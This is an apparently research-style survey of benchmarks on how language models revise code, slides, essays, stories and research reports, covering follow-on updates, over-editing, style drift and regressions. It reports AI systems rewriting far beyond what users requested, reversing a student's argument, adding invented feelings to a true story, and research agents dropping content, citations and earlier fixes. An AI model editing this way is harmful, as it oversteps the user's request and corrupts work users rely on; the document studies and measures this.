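This revision changes three words, the same number as the minimal fix, so its excess edit distance is zero, but the three rates show both faults.

#### How often models make the follow-on changes

The benchmark has 122 tasks, which together require updates to 1,907 sentences. About 65% of these sentences repeat the old number, and another 12% contain a standard label such as "medium-scale". The rest are harder because they express the fact in other words. For example, if a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, "neither tiny nor sprawling" and "a few hundred items" no longer fit.

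On 461 of these harder cases, five systems made between 14.8% and 70.5% of the required updates, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. When it failed, it mostly left the dependent sentence unchanged. The scoring gave no credit for 17 sentences that the model had correctly deleted. Counting them would raise its score to about 74%.

Opus 4.7's score fell from 70.5% to 55.5% when it was asked to write a short plan before revising. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left out some of the dependent sentences or made the model too cautious, but the results don't show which.

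The rate depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard sentences. On a version of the benchmark with both kinds, a simple find-and-replace program made 75% of the required updates, and four language models made between 77% and 90%. A program that changed only the direct targets made 4%. A model that strictly followed the "edit-only" instruction described earlier would do much the same.

The artificial papers may be easier or harder to revise than real ones, but descriptive claims that depend on a number do seem common in real papers. A model searched 199 recent papers on language-model benchmarks and datasets and found such a claim in 74 of them.

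#### What the sentence labels leave to a judge

An updated sentence can have many correct wordings, so the scoring relies heavily on a model judge. A program first looks for the new value or a listed synonym. If it doesn't find one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether the sentence now has the right meaning. Of the 325 hard updates credited to Opus 4.7, the program matched 30 and Sonnet accepted the other 295. Without the judge, the best system would have scored under 7%.

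Sonnet agreed well with an independent human rater on whether the harder sentences had changed correctly (kappa = 0.87), but the comparison covered only 30 sentences.

Sonnet also checks whether a protected sentence was damaged, and it doesn't count harmless rewording as damage. Changing "kilograms" to "kg", for example, would not raise the Collateral Damage Rate. The rate therefore measures only regressions, not every collateral change. It can also be wrong, since in one of the 122 tasks Sonnet reported damage in a paper that a program had returned unchanged.

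A label for a whole sentence can also be too coarse. If a model changed sentence 5 to "eight years after Kennedy's 1962 speech", the matching program would find the new value "eight" and no "seven", and accept the update. It would miss the wrong year for the speech because the sentence isn't protected. Finer labels would avoid this problem but take more work.

### Slides, where some changes are optional

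*EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) applies finer labels to presentations. Its benchmark, DeckEdit-Bench, has 183 editing tasks on 28 slide decks made by people. A slide consists of separate objects, such as text boxes, pictures and charts, so a program can compare each object's position, colour, font and content before and after an edit.

The researchers labelled every object on the slides a request covers as target, acceptable or forbidden. Target objects must change, forbidden objects must not, and acceptable objects may stay the same or change in specified ways.

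The acceptable label covers requests that reasonable people could read differently. If a user wants a new font for all body text, it isn't clear whether footnotes count. The benchmark accepts footnotes in either the old or the new font, but penalises changes to their size, colour or wording. A similar label for text would accept either "kilograms" or "kg", but not "pounds".

Two of the benchmark's measures concern unrequested change:

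Preservation = undamaged slides among those correctly targeted / all correctly targeted slides

Over-edit = slides changed outside the request / (slides changed outside the request + correctly targeted slides)

Suppose a request covers ten slides and a system edits the right objects on all of them. It also shifts a picture on one of them and recolours the titles of two slides outside the request. Preservation is 9/10, or 90%, and Over-edit is 2/12, or about 17%. Over-edit counts changes to slides that the request didn't cover. It doesn't measure whether a requested change was larger than necessary, which the benchmark grades separately. That grade marks an edit as only partly correct if, for example, a title moves when the user asked only for a new colour.

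The table shows five of the twelve combinations of system and model in the comparison.

| System and model | Tasks completed without error | Over-edit | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditPPT, Sonnet 5 | 74.3% | 0.30% | 97.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 73.8% | 0.88% | 93.9% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 53.6% | 1.55% | 84.7% |
| PPTPilot, gpt-6-sol | 51.4% | 0.68% | 98.3% |
| Talk to Your Slides, gpt-6-sol | 35.5% | 6.23% | 93.6% |

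PPTPilot has the best preservation in this table, but it returned no modified deck for 36 of the 183 tasks, and those tasks don't count towards preservation. Talk to Your Slides preserved about as much as Claude Code with Sonnet 5 on the slides it was supposed to edit, but was far more likely to change other slides.

A test of the EditPPT system shows even more clearly why both measures are necessary. The system normally has one component that identifies the right objects and several specialised ones, each with a limited set of editing tools. When the researchers gave the whole job to a single agent with all the tools, preservation fell only from 98.9% to 98.7%. But the single agent changed 98 slides outside the requests, compared with nine for the full system, and Over-edit rose from 0.54% to 5.59%.

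The rules settle 157 of the 183 tasks without a model judge, but they can't detect every problem a viewer would see. If a model replaces "EVA" with a long explanation, the new text may run over the edge of its box even though no forbidden object has changed. In a separate check of 3,149 edited slides, the researchers found a new visual defect in 116, or 3.7%. Two people reviewed 88 of these, and at least one reviewer confirmed a defect in 72.

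The labels also depend on who writes them, because another group of annotators could draw the boundaries between forbidden, acceptable and required objects differently. When the researchers treated every acceptable object as forbidden, or as a required target, the share of tasks their own system completed fell by up to 5.5 percentage points.

### Model judges with an over-editing scale

Labelling every sentence or object is slow, so evaluators may prefer to ask a model judge how much unnecessary change a revision contains. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, use such a scale to evaluate systems that clean web pages before language models train on them. The systems are supposed to remove advertisements and menus but keep the useful text word for word. The judge sees the original and the cleaned version, and gives a mark for "No Over-Editing":

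| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 | The clean parts of the text are untouched |
| 1 | Minor unnecessary edits, such as changed or reordered words |
| 0 | Significant rewriting, summarising or added content |

The same judge marks four other aspects, including whether the cleaned version kept all the valuable content, so an unnecessary deletion can lower a different mark from an unnecessary rewording. For example, a revision of the Apollo paragraph that dropped sentence 4 and changed nothing else might lose marks for lost content but none for over-editing.

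DeepSeek-V3.2 applied the scale to 80,000 documents cleaned by two systems, UltraX and ProX-C. For over-editing, UltraX averaged 1.988 out of 2 and ProX-C averaged 1.974, and they tied on 97.41% of the documents. The scale therefore barely distinguishes the two systems.

High scores were expected because both systems carry out specific editing commands instead of rewriting the whole document. But the scores alone can't rule out that the judge missed small changes. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also produced the cleaned texts that UltraX learned from, so it may have been biased toward the same kinds of edits.

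In Kruthof's test, Sonnet sorted 60 prepared revisions of protected sentences into categories ranging from preserved to seriously damaged. It chose the exact category for 70% of them, but was right about whether the sentence was damaged at all for 95%. A judge may thus be fairly reliable at detecting harm but much less reliable at distinguishing an untouched sentence from a harmlessly reworded one. A program can make that second distinction by comparing the words, so the judge would only need to assess the changes the program finds.

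### Changes that a user might welcome

Suppose the original Apollo paragraph misspelled Armstrong's name and the model corrected it, though the critique hadn't mentioned the error. Most readers would be pleased, but edit distance and excess edit distance would count the correction as extra change. The rules in DeckEdit-Bench would count a similar correction on a slide as damage, unless the annotators had marked it as acceptable. The judge in EditPropBench would probably treat it as harmless, but the correction wouldn't improve the revision's score.

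Real drafts often have faults that the critic missed. A strict measure of unrequested change would penalise a model for fixing them, and a model trained on that measure could learn to leave them in place. Benchmarks can largely avoid this problem by starting from sound material. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, the functions worked before the researchers planted errors in them, so a model had little else to repair.

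When the correct answer is known, an evaluator can give credit for fixes that nobody requested, as the logic-puzzle experiments did for corrections to wrong cells that the feedback hadn't named. Most prose has no answer key, and people disagree about what counts as an improvement. For example, a user with a word limit may not want an added sentence about the launch that another user would welcome.

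Researchers could ask users about each unrequested change and report the share accepted. Martin and Van Durme's system would suit this test because it lists each proposed fact, and any conflict with the existing text, for a reviewer to approve or reject before rewriting begins. Their experiments ran without human reviewers, so they don't show how many proposals people would have accepted.

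## Rewriting far beyond what was asked

Over-editing is a failure even when the result is correct. It gives the user more to check, and any error the model introduced is harder to find among forty changed words than among three. It also discards choices that nobody criticised. The Apollo paragraph, for example, might have five short sentences because the user wrote it for a museum label.

### A one-line bug and 60 new lines

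The clearest evidence of over-editing comes from code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan describe a Python function with an off-by-one error, where a boundary is one too high or too low. Changing one line makes the function pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60, which check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Its version also passes all five tests, but none of them requires the additions.

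The researchers gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug didn't require a long repair. Newer models didn't consistently make smaller changes than the ones they replaced.

The benchmark's 400 functions average about ten lines of executable code, and the minimal fix for their planted errors never changes more than two lines. The models received no written critique, only the specification, the faulty function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The results therefore show how models repair code when they have to find the fault themselves. The word "complete" may have encouraged some of the additions.

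The table gives results for six models with reasoning switched on. Excess is the edit distance beyond the minimal fix, averaged over the repairs that passed.

| Model | Plain request: passed / excess | Asked to keep the original code: passed / excess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% / 0.07 | 93.0% / 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% / 0.10 | 87.8% / 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% / 0.14 | 87.7% / 0.08 |
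| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% / 0.30 | 83.3% / 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% / 0.39 | 81.0% / 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% / 0.44 | 78.5% / 0.23 |

For a repair that keeps the average function's length of 110 tokens, an excess of 0.07 means about eight unnecessary token changes, and 0.30 means about 33. With the plain request, GPT-5.5's excess was four times that of Opus 4.7, but it repaired fewer functions, so the larger rewrites weren't needed to get the code to work.

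The amount of unnecessary rewriting is uneven across repairs, which averages don't show. On an expanded set of 2,000 faulty functions, five models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third of these had no excess, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 530 (6%) reached 0.5 or more, and 213 of those came from GPT-5.5.

### What the extra code does

GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 largest rewrites into categories that it had helped to design. A repair could belong to several.

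| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | A check on numeric data needed a small correction, and GPT-5.5 added JSON parsing and handling for several other kinds of input |
| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift: different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
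| Feature accretion: unrequested extras | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added a curve, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Dependency fallback: backup resources or data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 built in its own list of common words to ignore |

The two largest categories swap places when GPT-5.5's own repairs are excluded, so their order reflects the mix of models more than over-editing in general. Contract drift is the most worrying category because a program that reads the measurements line by line could stop working after the change to a JSON array, even though the repaired function passes its tests.

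The amount of excess rewriting also varied with the kind of bug. Errors in slices, which select part of a list, led to the highest average excess (0.35), followed by errors in list positions and sort order (both 0.24). Inverted conditions added the most structural complexity. The figure for slices may rest on few examples, since only three of the 400 main tasks contain such an error. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models repaired 87.4% of the slice errors, the best rate among the bug types that Zhu, Lim and Kan single out for large rewrites. They suggest that ambiguity matters, because a list position that is wrong by one can look like a sign that the function doesn't handle short lists properly, and the model adds a check.

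More reasoning didn't reliably reduce excess. The average fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 0.101 to 0.094), but rose slightly for Opus 4.7 (from 0.070 to 0.075) and more for GPT-5.4 (from 0.33 to 0.39). GPT-5.5's average stayed at 0.30, but its repairs became more complex.

In a family of Qwen coding models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs but did not always rewrite less. Excess rewriting rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion version to 0.127 in the 32-billion version.

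### Asking for the original code back

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for smaller changes. The researchers repeated the test with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request. Across 50 settings (each a model with or without reasoning), average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points. Excess fell in all 50 settings, and the pass rate rose in 40.

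The higher pass rate suggests that some repairs had failed because the model changed something that already worked. But that can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.5 nearly halved its excess and gained only one point, while GPT-5.4 gained almost nine. The added words also hint to the model that most of the function is right, which is always true in this benchmark. If a draft were mostly wrong, the same instruction could encourage a model to keep its errors.

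Stricter wording reduced excess further in a test with Qwen3 14B:

| Instruction | Passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| None about preservation | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change no more than three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit suits a benchmark in which no fix needs more than two lines. A user who doesn't know where the bug is would have to guess how many lines to allow, so asking for the smallest possible patch seems the better general instruction.

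Training can make small edits the default. In one study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to imitate minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of test functions with the kinds of errors it had trained on, but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. Its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries repairs and receives a score for each, worked much better. A repair that passed its tests scored 0.1 minus its excess, and one that failed scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a broken one. The trained model fixed 78.2% of functions with new kinds of errors, at an average excess of 0.050, and its general coding score held steady at 33.2%. When the reward covered only correctness, which gives a model no reason to keep its edits small, excess was 0.189.

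The model also made smaller edits on real Java bugs after training, changing an average of 35.3 tokens instead of 51.9. But it fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

### Students and models revise the same essays

Prose seldom has a known minimal fix, so *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses human revisions for comparison. These come from *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a collection of essays for which 86 university students each wrote a draft for or against self-driving cars, received written feedback from an expert and revised the draft.

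Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main comparison, the models received the same expert feedback as the students and one of five instructions, such as to revise the essay, correct its grammar or expand on its ideas. In separate runs, the models revised the essays without the feedback.

The models changed the essays much more than the students did. One measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often each word appears in two texts and is zero if the frequencies are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general instruction to revise, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.48, and it changed the essays least of the three models. Many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. The models also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed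 their use of each word class by less than 5%.

Some changes reversed what the student meant. One student argued that America may not be ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer follows.

That is a bad edit, but the averages don't show how much of the other change was unnecessary. A sample message in *ArgRewrite V.2* tells a student that the essay's position is unclear, its ideas are out of order and it lacks a rebuttal. Fixing all of that takes new paragraphs and a lot of rearranging. The comparison measures how far each revision moved from the draft, not whether it addressed the feedback. Some students may have changed little because they skipped the hardest points, so part of the gap may come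 from students correcting too little rather than models editing too much.

Abdulhai and colleagues also report large shifts under a prompt they describe as requesting minimal edits. But the prompt in their appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a full rewrite of similar length. Claude 3.5 Haiku's vocabulary changed more under this prompt (0.57) than under the general one (0.48). The result is therefore poor evidence that models ignore requests for small edits.

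The grammar instruction is a fairer test. The researchers measured shifts in meaning with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Without expert feedback, grammar revisions moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With feedback, the shift was about three times as large for Gemini (0.033) and GPT-5 mini (0.042). Much of the extra change probably came from the models following the expert's requests, such as adding a rebuttal, which conflicted with the instruction to correct the grammar. Users can avoid this conflict by stating whether a critique is background or something the model should act on.

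### What a request to preserve voice prevents

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) directly tests preservation instructions in prose. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed speech. The prompts contained no critique and asked the models to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", or simply to rewrite it. Changes in wording are to be expected when a model is asked to rewrite a story, so the instruction to preserve voice is the most relevant to over-editing.

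Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and first-person pronouns, and expressed each change in standard deviations. The average change was 1.11 with the ordinary request to improve, 1.16 with the request to rewrite and 0.76 with the request to preserve voice. The voice instruction reduced the change by about a third, but 0.76 is still close to 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

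It worked much better for some features than for others:

| Feature | Change with the ordinary request | How much of the effect the voice instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | +14% | about 55% |
| Word length | +9% | about 55% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | about 10–15% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% | about 10–15% |
| Contractions | −31% | nearly all, on average |

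The models add emotion words and longer words, and remove first-person pronouns and function words. Van Nuenen therefore suggests, as one possible interpretation, that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. A writer who asks a model to restore their voice may get fewer of these additions but still lose many of their first-person pronouns.

Contractions don't fit this pattern, because the voice instruction prevented most of their loss. Clauses with verbs of action or perception, such as "I walked", don't fit it either. They became less common with the ordinary request but hardly changed when the prompt mentioned voice. Retrospective phrases such as "looking back", which are additions, still increased. Proportions also make it hard to separate additions from removals. If a model keeps every "I" but adds twenty other words, the share of first-person pronouns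 falls. The asymmetry is plausible, but counting the words each model inserted and deleted would test it better.

Asking a model to preserve the author's voice can also lead it to add things the author didn't write. In one story, the narrator messages a stranger whose username is "disgusting trash" and explains, "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy, including strangers." Given this instruction, Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers," which give the narrator of a true story feelings and a turn of phrase that were not in the original. Asking it to keep the contractions and add no new feelings might work better, as stricter wording did for code.

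### Regeneration or distrust of the original

One explanation for over-editing is that the model writes the text again instead of editing it. A chat model that returns a complete revision has to produce every word, including the words that should stay the same. Wherever it doesn't copy those words, the text is likely to move towards the model's usual style.

The changes in the personal stories fit this explanation. All three models moved the 13 features in the same direction under the ordinary request, and the rewritten stories resembled one another more than the originals did. Contractions fell most in transcribed speech and least in written recollections, which were already closer to the models' usual style. But the drop in contractions could also be deliberate clean-up, since informal speech has more to tidy.

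In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested whether models improve their answers when they revise without new information. People and five models answered questions, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. On a multiple-choice maths task, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. For four of the models, revising was not significantly better or worse than answering again from scratch, and for the fifth it was slightly worse. On a task of rating film reviews from 1 to 10, people's average error fell by 18%, while every model's error grew, by between 5% and 29%.

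Part of the damage came from the prompt, which asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When the researchers told them to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and the losses shrank. The models changed wrong maths answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Tao and colleagues treat this as a sign that models can detect errors, but simply regenerating the answers could produce the same pattern, because a model tends to be wrong on questions where its answers vary.

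These results support the idea of regeneration only for revisions made without a critique, because a critique adds new information. The tasks also involved choosing answers and ratings rather than editing prose or code, and most of the models date from 2024. When the researchers told the models that an answer was correct, the models kept it in at least 97% of cases. Telling a model which parts of a draft are right may therefore keep it from changing them, although keeping a single answer is much easier than keeping a page of prose.

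Regeneration doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to a function, because careless copying would rename variables and rearrange statements, not add input checks and curve resampling. The other explanation is that the model responds to one fault as if the whole text were unreliable. Zhu, Lim and Kan similarly argue that models behave as if they had been asked for robust code rather than a repair of the user's code. The frequency of defensive checks fits this explanation, and so does the effect of asking the model to keep the original. Telling Qwen3 14B to locate the bug before fixing it more than halved its excess changes, perhaps because locating the fault gave the model less reason to treat the rest as unreliable.

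The request may create some of that doubt, because "What is wrong?" doesn't specify where the problem is, and "complete" implies that something is missing. One test would be to replace the request with a precise critique, such as "the comparison in line 6 should include equality". If the extra checks disappeared, general doubt about the function probably caused them. In a second experiment, the model could issue commands to replace particular passages, while a program left everything else unchanged. If over-editing dropped sharply, regeneration would be the likelier cause. For now, distrust of the original seems to explain the largest code rewrites better, while regeneration seems to better explain small shifts in prose, such as "can't" becoming "cannot".

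### When a broad rewrite is what the user wants

People often ask for help because they want a better text, and they may not know everything that is wrong with it, so a model that fixed only the problems they named would be of limited use. Some of the added code could also be valuable, since a function that receives files from the public may need checks that a five-test benchmark doesn't require. A large change isn't always excessive, because it can be a valid alternative fix, like some of the high-excess repairs in the audit described earlier.

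Some evidence suggests that users don't mind losing control of the wording. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who had the model generate much of the text found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, but reported similar satisfaction. This shows that some people will accept this loss when they start from a blank page, but not that they would accept it after asking for two corrections to a finished draft.

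The defence works best when the request or the critique is broad. A request to "make this clearer" applies to the whole text, and a critique such as "the ideas are out of order" can't be fixed one word at a time. *When Models Edit Too Much* excludes redesigns and new features for the same reason. A broad rewrite is also reasonable when the user wrote the draft quickly and isn't attached to it, or when the new version is easy to check.

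Rewriting beyond the critique fails when the critique is specific and the rest of the text matters for reasons the model doesn't have access to. A lawyer may have negotiated a clause word by word, a colleague may already have reviewed the code, and a personal story may depend on how its narrator talks. In such cases, a user who doesn't mention a passage is more likely to want it kept than to want the model to improve it.

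If it is unclear which kind of request the user has made, the model can make the requested fix and offer anything else separately. Accepting the offer takes almost no effort, whereas undoing an unwanted rewrite can take longer than the original correction. For the Apollo paragraph, the model could return the text with three words changed and add a note below: "The paragraph doesn't mention the landing site. Would you like me to add it?"

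## New errors and lost content outside the criticised part

A regression makes correct content wrong or removes it, whereas an over-edited text can still be entirely true. Yen and colleagues found that regressions are one reason why a revision can meet every request and still fail its task.

### Lost content, new errors and undone fixes

Suppose the Apollo paragraph is now correct and the user asks for the landing site. The model adds "in the Sea of Tranquility" but also damages the text in one of these ways:

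| Damage | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost content | The sentence about lunar material disappears | A list of what the text contained |
| New error | "21.5 kilograms" becomes "21.5 pounds" | A source for each changed or added statement |
| Undone fix | "Moonwalk" turns back into an unexplained "EVA" | The earlier critiques |

No single check catches all three problems. A list of required topics would reveal the missing sentence but not the "pounds" error, because the text still covers the lunar material. A comparison with the first draft would miss the undone fix, because both texts use "EVA".

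Whether a change does harm can depend on what the text is for. Removing a source's number from a sentence matters in a research report but not on a museum label. Evaluators also differ in which changes they penalise. *WordInferBench* (2026) tests how coding agents edit Word documents. A document fails its preservation check if a program finds any difference outside the requested edit in the objects it examines. The break rate in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* counts only harm to required content, so an agent could reword every sentence of a report and still have a break rate of zero.

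### Research agents revising their own reports

*Beyond Single-shot Writing*, first published in January 2026 and updated in November, studies deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. For its evaluation, called MR DRE, five agents wrote reports on 266 questions from three existing datasets. Experts had already listed criteria for a good report on each question, with an average of between 13 and 26 criteria depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1 mini scored each criterion 0 if the report didn't cover it, 0.5 if it covered it partly and 1 if it covered it fully. A report's coverage is the weighted average of these scores.

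Each agent then revised its report after one of three kinds of message:

- Content feedback asked for something the report lacked. For example, one message asked for an explanation of how a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one.
- Format feedback asked for a change of presentation, such as a glossary or bold type for key terms.
- A request for self-reflection told the agent only to reflect on the report and revise it.

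GPT-4.1 mini wrote the content messages from criteria that the report didn't fully meet. Two researchers checked 50 content messages and 50 format messages. They found all of them natural and nearly all specific enough to act on, and judged that no format message required changing the content.

The researchers measured the revisions with two rates:

Incorporation rate = requested criteria fully covered after the revision / all requested criteria

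Break rate = criteria whose score fell / criteria that scored above 0 before the revision

For format feedback, the incorporation rate is instead a yes-or-no verdict by the judge.

Suppose a report about Apollo 11 has six criteria of equal weight, and the user asks for the landing site:

| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the landing | 1 | 1 |
| Who walked on the Moon and who stayed in orbit | 1 | 1 |
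| Length of the moonwalk | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the lunar material | 1 | 0 |
| Kennedy's goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Landing site (requested) | 0 | 1 |

The agent made the one change the user asked for, so the incorporation rate is 100%. But two of the five criteria that scored above zero before the revision scored lower after it, so the break rate is 40%. Coverage dropped from 75% to 67%.

The break rate mostly measures lost content. One dataset also lists things that a report should not contain, such as misinformation, and for that dataset the rate also counts revisions that add them. Other new errors can go uncounted.

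#### How much the agents broke

The agents carried out most requests, but all of them damaged other content.

| Agent | Content requests met | Broken after content feedback | Broken after format feedback | Broken after self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
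| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain's Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 16% to 28%, which matches the agents' averages over the three kinds of message. The range is higher, 23.5% to 38.6%, after content feedback, the kind closest to an ordinary critique.

Several of these systems use models that are now old. The OpenAI agent ran on o4-mini, and LangChain's ran on GPT-4.1 mini, with the smaller GPT-4.1 nano for summaries. The researchers also ran the stronger o3 version of OpenAI's agent on ten questions, at an estimated $5 to $8 per report, and it broke 19.1% of covered criteria after content feedback. Ten questions are too few to compare with the table, but the problem clearly persisted with a stronger model.

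The break rate counts a fall from 1 to 0.5 the same as a fall from 1 to 0 and ignores anything the agent gained elsewhere, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that a report lost 30% of its content. OpenAI's agent broke 29.7% of covered criteria after content feedback, but its coverage dropped by only 2 to 9 points, depending on the dataset. Coverage should have gone up, because the user had asked for an addition, but it did so only for DR Tulu, on two of the three datasets.

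The damage after format feedback is harder to excuse, because no content had to change. In one case, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in a report about the software company Palantir. The revised passage left out a paragraph and no longer mentioned Foundry, the company's software for commercial customers. It also added details that a user who asked only for varied sentence lengths wouldn't expect to have to check, such as a claim that Palantir's other main product linked financial records and travel logs.

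However, following some format requests could reasonably reduce coverage a little. One template was a request for language suited to a reader with no prior knowledge, and a good simplification might drop a technical detail that earns credit under the criteria. The researchers checked the messages for this problem, but a request that doesn't call for any change in content can still be hard to follow without cutting something.

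#### Citations that no longer support the text

The researchers also measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that their sources support. They left out Tongyi's agent, which its developers hadn't trained to cite sources. After content feedback, faithfulness fell by 4 to 6 points for DR Tulu, 10 to 17 for OpenAI's agent and 9 to 27 for Sonar. After self-reflection, 68% of Sonar's reports had no citations.

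OpenAI's agent lost good citations and ended up with more bad ones. After content feedback, the number of cited claims in its average report fell from 29.3 to 23.0. The number supported by their sources fell from 20.6 to 11.4, so the number without support rose from 8.7 to 11.6. A model judged support from summaries of the web pages and may have missed relevant passages, but it judged the original reports the same way, so this doesn't easily explain the rise.

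A user who checks only for missing topics won't notice lost citations. In one example, an agent revised a report on the DeepSeek models, and the list of sources shrank from 34 to 20. The markers linking sentences to sources also disappeared, so a reader could no longer tell which source supported which claim.

#### Checking the judge

The judge could report content as lost when the revision had only paraphrased it. To check for this, two of the researchers examined 30 criteria that the judge had marked as satisfied before the revision and broken after it. They agreed with 95.0% of its verdicts on the original reports and 96.7% of its verdicts on the revisions.

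A break is real only if both verdicts are right, so roughly one in twelve reported breaks could be false if the errors fell on different criteria. That would lower a break rate of 30% to about 27.5%. The sample is small, and it can't be used to estimate how many breaks the judge missed because it contains only reported ones. LangChain's agent had a break rate of only 8.5% after self-reflection, which limits how much of the 38.6% after content feedback could come from an inconsistent judge.

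### Later requests and earlier fixes

On 75 of the questions, the researchers kept giving content feedback until each agent had written four versions. They compared actual coverage with what an agent would reach if it met every request and broke nothing. By the fourth version, the gap ranged from 9 points for OpenAI's agent to 26 points for Sonar. Coverage rose gradually for three agents, but for Sonar and Tongyi it either fell or hardly rose.

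Agents also undid their own fixes. After one revision, Sonar's reports met 90% of the requests made so far, but after three revisions they met only 66%. They still met about 90% of the newest requests, which implies that they met only a little over half of the requests from the first two rounds. The earlier messages were in the agent's prompt the whole time, so it had the information it needed to keep those fixes.

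Sending several requests in one message worked better. All five agents gained more coverage, still met most of the requests, and broke a smaller share of earlier content. The researchers suggest that agents edit less disruptively when they have more to fix. Part of the drop in broken content may come from the measure itself. A request can concern a criterion that the report already partly covers, and an agent is unlikely to make that criterion worse when the user has just asked for it. With more requests, this applies to more of the criteria.

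Either way, someone with three requests for a long report is probably better off sending them together, because each separate message gives the agent another chance to break something. In the logic puzzles described earlier, the same number of corrections worked better in smaller batches, but an extra round there did little damage to correct cells.

### An edit plan and a separate reviser

The researchers tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, with a fixed instruction to follow only those steps and avoid rewriting the whole report. In the second, a general model, Qwen3 30B, replaced the research agent for the revision and could search the web up to ten times. The table gives the break rates.

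| Agent and feedback | No remedy | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

These remedies helped a lot with content feedback, although the paper presents them as insufficient. The separate reviser, a fairly small model, had a break rate almost two-thirds lower than that of the systems that had written the reports, and it met slightly more of the requests. This suggests that much of the damage comes from how research agents work, perhaps because they redo the research and writing when a local edit would be enough.

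Neither remedy helped much with format feedback, where a request such as "use clearer language" applies to every sentence and a plan can't confine the changes to one place. Citations didn't recover either. The separate reviser kept the topics but not the evidence for them. With it, the citation faithfulness of OpenAI's reports fell by 30.4 points after content feedback, compared with 22.2 points without a remedy.

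A strict plan may also make a model miss more of the required follow-on changes, a problem that MR DRE doesn't measure. Kruthof found that a model made fewer of these changes when it wrote a plan first, and an instruction to do nothing outside the plan could make such omissions more common.

### Documents after twenty edits

MR DRE stops after three revisions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured damage over much longer series of edits. They tested 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which was published in April and covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

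Checking thousands of edits would normally require a correct answer for each. The researchers avoided this by using edits that another instruction can reverse. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new conversation, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them again in order of date. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference in content is damage:

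Score = similarity(original, document after the edit and its reversal)

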